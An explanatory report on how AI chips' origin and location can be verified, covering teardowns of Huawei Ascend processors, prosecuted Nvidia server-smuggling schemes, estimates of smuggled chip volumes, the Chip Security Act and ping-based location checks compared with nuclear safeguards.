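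TechInsights, a Canadian teardown company, bought a Huawei Atlas 300T A2 accelerator card and ground down its processor, according to heise online's *Surprise*. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Processors Were Made by TSMC* reported the result in October 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* questioned the report, arguing that Huawei could not possibly have passed off such a complex design as an intermediary's.

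The teardown showed that TSMC had made the die in Huawei's 910B, but not how it reached Huawei. TSMC could trace it because a foundry prints each die from masks made for a particular order, so it can compare a die with the designs its customers have sent. The die matched one that Sophgo had ordered. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and told the US government. By 2025, Sophgo's orders had dropped to zero (Chen, 2025, *Weekly news roundup*).

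The Commerce Department also acted quickly, telling TSMC in November 2024 to stop supplying Chinese customers with advanced chips that could be used for AI, according to Taiwan News. In January 2025 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Until then, a customer could evade the controls by lying to a foundry about a chip's specifications. The rule, published as *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), requires a foundry to presume that a chip made with a 16-nanometre or finer process is a restricted AI chip, unless it can show that an exception applies.

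The penalties have taken longer. In April 2025, Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) reported on a possible fine, and 16 months later the House committee's chairman still called it "potential". The rule's legal force also came into doubt, because it relied on a licence requirement in another regulation that the government stopped enforcing in May 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), argued that this had reopened the loophole. The House chairman saw an ambiguity and believed that TSMC was still following the rule. BIS seems to have thought so too, since it extended one of the rule's deadlines in April 2026 (BIS, 2026). In November, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) described new controls that no longer let foundries rely on a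 customer's account of how a chip performs.

### How a teardown works

TechInsights sells most of its measurements to subscribers. SemiAnalysis, which has opened a competing laboratory, published a detailed teardown in June 2026, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). It compares Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor that SMIC makes with its N+3 process, with a MediaTek phone chip that TSMC makes with its N6 process. Analysts can examine an Ascend in the same way.

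1. **Examine the package.** Analysts copy the part numbers and date codes printed on the outside, and use X-rays to see how many dies are inside and how large they are. One memory package in a Huawei phone had a code for the 45th week of 2025.
2. **Expose the die.** They remove the package with heat, acid or a grinder.
3. **Photograph it.** Cores, caches and memory circuits look different under a microscope. Companies reuse these blocks from one product to the next, so the layout helps to identify the designer. Some dies also have the maker's letters on them, such as "SEC" on Samsung's memory.
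4. **Cut cross-sections.** Analysts take slices so thin that a beam of electrons can pass through them, and image the transistors and wiring in an electron microscope. They cut in two directions, because alternate layers of wire run at right angles to each other.
5. **Measure the pitches.** A pitch is the distance from one repeated feature to the next, such as from one wire to its neighbour.
6. **Compare the results with known processes.** The best reference is another chip whose maker is not in doubt.

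The table gives four of the dimensions in nanometres. A standard cell is the small block of fixed height from which designers build logic circuits. N+2 is SMIC's previous process, and reports had attributed the 910B to it. Three of the N+2 figures are calculated from the percentage changes that the STEEL team reports.

| Dimension | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 | 57 | 57 |
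| Height of a standard cell | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Wire pitch, lowest layer | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Wire pitch, second layer | 42 | 38 | 57 |

An analyst could mistake SMIC's N+3 process for TSMC's N6 by measuring only the gates, or N+2 for N6 by measuring only the lowest wires. The second wiring layer distinguishes both SMIC processes from N6, because SMIC fits three wires into the space of two gates and N6 has one wire per gate. But TSMC has also used this three-to-two arrangement, including in N7+, the process it used for the original Ascend 910. An analyst therefore needs to measure a combination of dimensions to identify the process. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* likewise covers the layout, the wiring layers and the memory cells.

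Individual measurements can mislead. On the TSMC chip, the STEEL team measured a pitch of about 43 nanometres in a layer where they expected 40, probably because the wires there were sparse. One cut through the Kirin's graphics section showed a pattern of transistors that looked like an unusual kind of logic, but a chemical analysis showed that the team had missed the logic and cut through the memory beside it. They also warn that their finest measurements come from only a few cuts.

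### The 910C and its memory

Huawei's next model, the 910C, combines two 910B dies in one package. In August 2025 TechInsights (2025) announced that it had obtained and analysed one. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported in October that TechInsights had again found TSMC dies, this time in several samples.

This could have meant that TSMC was still supplying Huawei through someone else. According to Bloomberg, TSMC replied that the dies appeared to be the same ones TechInsights had analysed a year earlier, and that it had since stopped making them. Huawei had a stockpile, so a processor it packaged in 2025 could contain dies made in 2024 or earlier. A date code on the package would show the date of assembly, which may be long after TSMC made the dies.

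The memory was even harder to interpret. One sample contained high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and another from SK Hynix, both of an older type. SK Hynix said it had stopped all dealings with Huawei in 2020, and Samsung said it did no business with restricted companies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks to China, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of American memory controls in December 2024 and their start, and that some memory later entered China attached to chips that did not work. Stacks from any of these shipments could look identical under a microscope, so the teardown proved who had made the memory but not that anyone had broken the law.

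### Compared with isotopes

A chip's internal dimensions and a particle's isotopes both result from a production process. Analysts can measure either from a tiny sample, and both are hard to forge. Anyone can sand the label off a package and print a new one, but to make a die with the internal dimensions of a TSMC die, SMIC would have to run a different process, with different masks and perhaps different machines.

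Reference samples are much easier to get for chips than for centrifuges. The IAEA had to wait for Pakistan's centrifuge parts, whereas the STEEL team used a phone processor that cost about $100.

Like isotopes, the dimensions identify a process more reliably than a place. The STEEL team reports that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. An analyst who found N+3 dimensions in a die might then be unable to tell which company had made it. This limits how well teardowns could expose a secret factory under an AI agreement. Chips from a factory that had developed its own process would match nothing in the reference collection, which would be a strong clue, but chips made with a process copied from a declared factory might look legitimate.

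Dating a chip is also less reliable than dating plutonium, because the manufacturer can print any date code it chooses, while americium builds up in plutonium at a rate nobody can change.

The most important difference is that uranium dust escapes from the equipment, whereas analysts must obtain a chip to study its structure. They usually destroy the chip when they examine it.

China has tried to make that harder. Six days after the report on the 910C, it put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List, which bars the company from doing business with anyone in China, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025). TechInsights continued its teardowns, and five months later it published *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026). But that chip came in a phone on general sale, and a state that made processors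 only for its own hidden clusters would not need to sell any.

Even with a chip in the laboratory, analysts cannot tell from its dimensions which building it was in or what it computed, and the wear on its transistors adds little information.

### From a few chips to the whole stock

A single genuine die from normal production suggests that the foundry made hundreds of others, and perhaps 1,500, because foundries usually process wafers in batches of 25 and each wafer holds about 60 large processors. The sample gives no upper limit on the number made, just as the dust from Yongbyon gave none for North Korea's plutonium.

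Opening even a large number of Ascends would not reveal how many dies Huawei obtained or what the wafers were worth. Estimates of the die count come from supply data. Claims Journal gives a total of nearly three million, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts it at 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 of the single-die 910B and 1.05 million of the two-die 910C. The House committee's letter cites SemiAnalysis for the value of the wafers, roughly $500 million.

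Teardowns are more useful for estimating what share of a stock came from each maker. In 2025 TechPowerUp quoted SemiAnalysis as saying that TSMC had made the "vast majority" of 910B and 910C processors, and SemiAnalysis supported this by pointing to samples held by TechInsights, the US government and others. Samples can support such a claim if there are enough of them and they are random. Suppose analysts open *n* chips, chosen at random from a large stock, and find TSMC dies in all of them. With 95 percent confidence, TSMC's share of the stock is then at least

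0.05^(1/*n*)

Opening three chips would establish that at least 37 percent of a stock came from one factory. Ten chips would raise that minimum to 74 percent, and 59 chips to 95 percent. Inspectors would therefore have to destroy dozens of processors to prove that nearly all of the stock came from one factory.

The Ascends that reached foreign laboratories were those somebody was able to buy, not a random sample, and several may have come from the same batch. A small sample can also miss variety. If TechInsights had opened only one of its two 910Cs, it would have found only one supplier of memory. The STEEL team found that Huawei had put Chinese memory in some phones of one model and Samsung memory in others.

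TSMC's share cannot be determined from supply figures either. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and that 653,000 of the 805,000 they expected for 2025 would be 910Cs. The two years' shipments would need roughly 2 million dies. TSMC's 2.9 million could have covered all of them, but Patel and colleagues report that Huawei was also using dies from SMIC.

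Inspectors under an AI agreement could do better with declared chips, because they could choose which ones to open from a complete list. They could check whether a state's processors came from the factories it had named. They could not sample a hidden stock at random. If they obtained one chip from it, they could identify the maker, but they would have to follow serial numbers and shipping records to find the others.

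## Smuggled Nvidia servers: serial numbers and paper trails

American prosecutors rely on such records to charge people with smuggling Nvidia chips to China. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and court cases from 2025 and 2026 show how some of the diverted chips were discovered. The smugglers were hiding hardware from a foreign government, as a state with an undeclared cluster would, but they had to move it through ordinary trade.

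### Hao Global and the SANDKYAN labels

Alan Hao Hsu owned a small Texas company called Hao Global. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. CyberScoop, which obtained the court documents, puts the number at more than 7,000. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them abroad as "adapter modules" and "computer servers". Hsu and the company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025.

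The Justice Department announced the pleas that December as part of a wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper. It also announced charges, then unproven, against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Prosecutors allege that Gong's workers received Nvidia chips at American warehouses and replaced the Nvidia labels with the name of a fake company, SANDKYAN. The export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreed that they should not mention China. After officials detained some equipment, Yuan allegedly discussed a false story to get it released.

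Officials seized chips worth more than $50 million but were too late to seize some others. The Justice Department did not say what had first led them to the network. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates the total scale of smuggling, uses a figure from Hsu's plea deal of 1,776 chips believed to have reached China.

### Thousands of dummy servers

A much larger case concerns three people linked to Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker: Wally Liaw, a co-founder; Steven Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant, as it pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

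In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that the three used a company in Southeast Asia as a false customer. They say Super Micro shipped servers to Taiwan and then to this company, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

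Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. At the same average price, $510 million would buy about 16,000. The alleged smugglers therefore moved more chips in a few weeks than the hypothetical 10,000-chip data center would need.

In August 2025, Super Micro's own compliance staff went to check and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors say these were non-working replicas and the real servers were already gone. The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection that December. The day before the inspection, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspectors' questions.

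Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 and has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, Reuters, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang is still at large. The allegations against both men remain unproven. Freifeld dates the start of the scheme to around 2024, but *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) dates it to around October 2023. If the earlier date is right, the scheme may have been running for as long as 22 months when the auditors counted the replicas.

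### What gave the smugglers away

The Justice Department's announcement does not explain what first exposed this scheme either. Epoch AI notes that the Commerce Department put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before the March 2026 indictment, so officials were already suspicious. The size of the orders was one warning sign, because prosecutors say the company had nowhere to store or use so many servers. Running 80,000 chips would take at least 80 MW, and an inspector could have compared that with the company's electricity contract without examining any servers.

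The Commerce Department gets its leads from trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies that report themselves, and visits to overseas buyers, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Officials have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

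People outside government have also found discrepancies. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. As with a nuclear material balance, comparing the two figures reveals a shortage, here about 50,000 chips, but doesn't show where they went. Epoch AI's estimate of how many went to China ranges from none to all of them. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company ownership records to trace likely routes, some of which ended at Chinese universities.

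These leads all came from sales, shipments, payments and people, not from physical traces of computing, so they are only as reliable as the people keeping the records. In the Super Micro case, employees of the sender and executives of the receiver allegedly prepared the false documents together, so a chip register that compared their entries would have shown no mismatch. Taiwanese prosecutors described a senior Nvidia manager as the "central figure" in another scheme, involving 130 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China.

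The paperwork can also be in order when the goods leave. In October 2026 police arrested Greg Lui, a Californian businessman accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China through third countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the declared destinations in a Los Angeles case were Malaysia and Singapore, which did not require a licence at the time. In November the Commerce Department said that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer was headquartered in the United States.

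### Labels, serial numbers and keys

A server has a serial number printed on its case and usually another copy in its firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. The GPU boards inside are numbered in a similar way. These numbers identify the hardware only if nobody has altered them or moved them to another machine. Gregory Allen, a policy researcher who testified to a House committee in 2025, cited an investigation by The Information, a technology news site. The investigation found that smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

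| Identifier | Who can read or check it | What it takes to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Printed label | Anyone who can see the equipment | A printer, or a hair dryer |
| Serial number in firmware | Anyone who can run management software on the machine | Access to the memory that stores it, and tools to rewrite it |
| Cryptographic key in the chip | Anyone who can send the chip a question and verify the answer | Extracting the secret from the silicon, or stealing the maker's own signing key |

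A chip's cryptographic identity consists of two linked numbers, a private key that never leaves the chip and a public key. The manufacturer signs a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. To check a chip, an inspector sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its private key, and the inspector verifies the signature with the public key. Somebody who records this exchange still lacks the private key, so they cannot sign the next random number. A smuggler could make a new pair of keys, but could not produce the manufacturer's signature for them.

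Nvidia's processors already contain a key of this kind, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, which cites James Petrie of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute on the company's documentation. If the inspectors in Southeast Asia had asked for signed replies, the replicas could not have given any. Even switching the machines on would have been a good test. If half the servers in a warehouse are dummies, an inspector who picks five at random has a 97 percent chance of picking at least one dummy (1 − 0.5^5).

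A better-equipped smuggler could still deceive an inspector who checked keys. A dummy with an internet connection could pass the random number to the real chip in China and send back the chip's signature. The signature would be valid because it identifies the chip, not its location. The extra delay might reveal the trick, and proposals for remote location checks also rely on measuring delay.

### Two identical chips

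Chips of the same type are interchangeable. A smuggled H200 trains AI models as well as an H200 exported under license, and a laboratory that opened both would find the same silicon.

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, and the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, which involved smuggled H200s (The Wire China, *Chasing the Chip Smugglers*, 2026). Several Chinese internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reports summarised in Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026). If a Chinese data center has 10,000 H200s, they could therefore be all legal, all smuggled or a mixture.

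To tell the difference, an inspector would have to read the chips' serial numbers or check their keys and compare them with Nvidia's records of who bought what. Without those records, examining the chips would not be enough.

### Where the figure of 450,000 comes from

Tavenner writes that, by one estimate, smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The most likely source is Epoch AI, whose middle estimate is 466,000 chips, with a 90 percent range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Many of these chips are faster than the H100, so their combined capacity is about 660,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is also close to Tavenner's number, but it is in H100-equivalents and corresponds to about 378,000 chips.

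Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. The first starts with chips leaving legitimate trade. Epoch AI listed the cases described by prosecutors and journalists, which involve about 157,000 chips, and adjusted this figure for false reports, chips that never arrived and schemes nobody noticed.

A rough version of the calculation shows which assumption matters most. The Super Micro case and Megaspeed account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers were diverted, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the midpoints gives 60,000 and 25,000, and the other cases add 27,000, for a total of 112,000. Epoch AI's typical allowance for inaccurate reporting removes a fifth, leaving about 90,000. Then

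total smuggled = 90,000 / share detected

If investigators and journalists detect 25 percent of smuggled chips, the total smuggled is 360,000. The total is 900,000 if they detect 10 percent and about 110,000 if they detect 80 percent. Epoch AI uses roughly this range of detection rates, with 25 percent as its middle value. Because nobody has measured the rate for chips, it based the range partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

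The second calculation starts with the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each sells in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who do not use these sellers. Its middle estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The agreement only mildly supports either figure, because the top of each range is about nine or ten times the bottom.

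Earlier estimates add little independent support. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the 2024 total at around 140,000 chips, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It relied on press reports and online sales listings, and called the listing data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk built on this estimate, and Epoch AI's second method follows it closely.

Officials have recovered far fewer chips than that. In Operation Gatekeeper, they seized $50 million worth. At about $23,000 each, the value of Hsu's chips, that would be about 2,200 chips, or half a percent of 466,000. Dennis reports that in a Tampa case, agents stopped a group from exporting 50 H200s after it had already exported 400 older chips through a company that called itself a realtor.

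Criminal charges cover many more chips. By Epoch AI's counts, the Super Micro, Hao Global and Tampa cases involve about 82,000, or 18 percent of the estimated total, although prosecutors have not shown that all of them reached China. Nearly all of the 82,000 come from the Super Micro case, and the other two cases account for less than 1 percent of the estimated total. The Lui case might add another 10,000 chips.

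### Looking for a state's hidden stock

Suppose an inspectorate thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a state is secretly buying chips, and that it would detect such purchases at the rate Epoch AI assumes for smuggling in general. If the chance of detection were 25 percent, finding nothing would lower the 10 percent suspicion to 7.7 percent. It would fall to 9.1 percent if the chance of detection were 10 percent, and to 2.2 percent if it were 80 percent. Epoch AI's rates describe the share of chips detected, so they are only a loose guide to the chance of catching any one buyer.

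A government could probably hide chips better than these smugglers did. Reselling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise, and reporters can count the dealers and ask about prices. A ministry buying for a hidden cluster would not advertise. It could take chips from a domestic factory, so that they never crossed a border, or keep some it already owned when an agreement began. The government would also control its own customs office and police, whereas the people in the American cases left evidence with suppliers, banks and warehouses that the United States could investigate.

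Inspectors would have some advantages too. A large purchase needs many participants, any of whom may talk. Epoch AI also notes that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, since investigators who catch a repeat offender can learn about earlier shipments. Prosecutors say messages in the Super Micro case included discussion of where in China the servers were to go. For an AI agreement, a list of delivery addresses could be more useful than the seized chips, if inspectors had the right to visit those sites.

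By then the chips may have moved again. The Super Micro auditors arrived about three months after $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. In that time, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could have exceeded the draft treaty's training limit many times over. Inspectors would be more likely to arrive in time if the chips regularly reported their location.

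## The Chip Security Act: adding a marker that chips lack

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would require exported American chips to report their location. The bill is meant to catch smugglers, but an inspectorate could use the same technique to verify an AI agreement. A chip that can sign messages can provide evidence of where it is, which its silicon alone would not reveal.

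### What the bill requires

The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in every covered chip before export, according to a clause quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), but by then it had become looser.

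*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country, "to the maximum extent practicable". The mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Commerce would choose, so the Act could take full effect without any chip reporting its location.

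Rehman, a blogger who admits having no legal experience, makes a sound practical objection to the audits. "Periodic" does not mean unannounced, and an owner who knows the date can prepare. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, one day was enough to put false serial numbers on dummy servers.

The bill also covers security mechanisms other than location verification. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, Commerce would have a year to study these mechanisms, including how well they resist tampering and what it would cost to defeat them at scale. Commerce could then make some of them compulsory within two years.

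By July 2026 lawmakers were trying to attach the Act and two other export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. One of the other bills would restrict chip sales to China, and the other would restrict sales of chip-making machines. Chow (2026) reported China's objection in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. He gave it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico calling this a "significant endorsement". Leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include the three bills in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.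 The Chip Security Act was therefore likely to become law, but its wording could change because the leaders had not released the final text as of 4 December.

### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based location verification has attracted the most attention of any method. It adds timing to the signed exchange that could have exposed the replicas in Southeast Asia. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, times the signed reply and checks the signature. It then converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

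If *t* is the time for the round trip and *v* is the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Suppose the reply arrives after 20 milliseconds. The signal had to go out and come back, so the chip is no further away than a signal can travel in 10 milliseconds. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second, so the chip is within about 3,000 km of the landmark. Light in optical fibre moves at about two thirds of that speed, so if the whole route is fibre, the chip is within about 2,000 km.

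The choice of limit can change the conclusion. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. If a landmark in Singapore received a chip's reply after 20 milliseconds, the fibre limit would rule out Shenzhen, but the light-speed limit would not. A cautious inspector would use the light-speed limit, because radio and satellite links carry signals at almost the full speed of light. The choice matters much less when the chip is close to the landmark. A reply in 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 km of Singapore even under the light-speed limit, and no part of mainland China is that near.

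An owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. This limit exposes a dummy server that forwards the challenge to a real chip elsewhere. A dummy in Singapore that relayed the challenge to a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer, so it would fail a test that allowed only 2.

Honest replies can also be slow, because cables take detours, routers delay traffic, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the distance limit set by the speed of light, so a landmark can get a tighter limit by repeating the challenge and keeping the fastest reply.

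Using several landmarks can narrow the area, because each reply confines the chip to a circle around one landmark and the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a statistical approach, in which analysts use past delays to each landmark to find the most likely position. This is more precise, but an owner could distort the result by slowing some of the replies, although the light-speed limits would still hold.

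Satellite navigation is more precise than either approach, but a GPS receiver calculates its own position, so an inspector has to trust both the receiver and the signals reaching it. Brass and Aarne (2024) concluded in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a location measured by timing a chip's replies would be harder to fake than a GPS position and still precise enough to enforce export controls.

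A timed reply shows only where the key is. If someone extracted the key from a chip, another machine could use it to answer from an approved building while the chip worked elsewhere. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends stronger physical protection for the key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. In small-scale tests, their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy.

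Governments may also object to revealing where their data centers are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a version in which the chip contacts the landmark, possibly without identifying itself, and measures the delay. The chip can then report only that it is inside a permitted area.

### Accuracy, cost and coverage

In October 2026 Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues at CSET published a study of ways to check where exported chips are. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

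To compare costs, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would find. In every scenario, pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections, though pings could still miss most of the diverted chips. Feldgoise said the method has "serious limitations" and would keep inspections for following up leads.

One limitation of location verification is its accuracy, which CSET puts at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even small network delays affect the estimate. A circle with a radius of 32 km covers about 3,200 square kilometres, which is larger than Luxembourg.

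That error is usually acceptable to an official who wants to know whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it is often too large for an inspector checking an AI agreement, who may need to distinguish the declared data center from an unlisted warehouse across town. A landmark inside the declared building could put a much tighter limit on where the chip might be, but the state would have to let inspectors install it and protect it from tampering.

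The bill's limited coverage is a larger problem for an AI agreement. The bill applies to chips exported from the United States or transferred abroad. It would not cover Huawei's processors or chips installed in American data centers, which hold most of the computing capacity sold since 2022, by Epoch AI's customs-based estimate. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would need both countries to add the feature to their own chips and accept landmarks that the other side trusted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of ping-based tracking as high, with a timescale of two to four years.

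A correct location also doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The Commerce Department announced a separate rule on remote access in November 2026 because customers could otherwise rent restricted chips in third countries.

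### Whether Nvidia could comply

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

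Foster has an interest in saying so and acknowledged that Nvidia had put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. But other evidence supports Foster on the basic technique. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, and CSET judged the method viable. The association's objection is stronger if "feasible" means that the checks work across a whole fleet against a government determined to deceive them, which no public test has shown.

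Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises another objection, arguing that compulsory location features could give attackers a way into the systems that use the chips. Nvidia has said that it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill explicitly forbids such features. But the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the Act as *requiring* a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. That answers the fear of a compulsory kill switch, but not the concern that any service listening for outside messages gives attackers something to probe.

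Nvidia already has software that does some of this. It announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their GPUs across several data centers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server readings and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Scott's committee three days later. The neoclouds will have to use the tool to verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports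 that the tool is free.

Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs, equivalent to about 1.4 percent of the Hopper and Blackwell chips it had shipped by October 2025. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement, did not list the chips it applies to, and did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

Nvidia also supports attestation, the signed report of a chip's identity, only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin GPUs. That leaves out the 4 million Hopper chips, including the H100s in the hypothetical data center. The demonstrations on H100s suggest that other software could check at least some of these chips, but the owner of a hidden cluster would have no reason to install it.

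### Seals and cameras

Nuclear inspectors have also long added markers. After the IAEA counts and measures the material in a container, an inspector can seal the container. If the seal is intact at the next visit, nobody has opened the container through that closure, and the inspector does not have to measure the contents again. Cameras serve the same purpose in places that people have to keep using, such as a fuel pond. The IAEA calls the result continuity of knowledge.

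Random marks inside the cap identify each of the agency's traditional metal seals. Staff photograph the marks before an inspector uses the seal and check them against the photographs afterwards, so a forger would have to reproduce the marks as well as the serial number. Tee and Happel's hardware fingerprint relies on the same idea.

A signed location check would provide continuity of knowledge for chips. Inspectors could count the processors in a declared hall once, then challenge them remotely every day. The landmark keeps the replies, so the record would survive the removal of the equipment. If 10,000 chips answered from a building in March but not in April, the owner could not erase the March replies. No trace left in an emptied data center identifies the chips that were there as specifically.

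Fleet Intelligence is less independent than an IAEA seal. The agency owns its seals and cameras and designs them to reveal tampering, whereas a cloud company runs Nvidia's software on its own servers. An inspectorate would want to operate the landmarks itself and check some of the results by visiting the chips.

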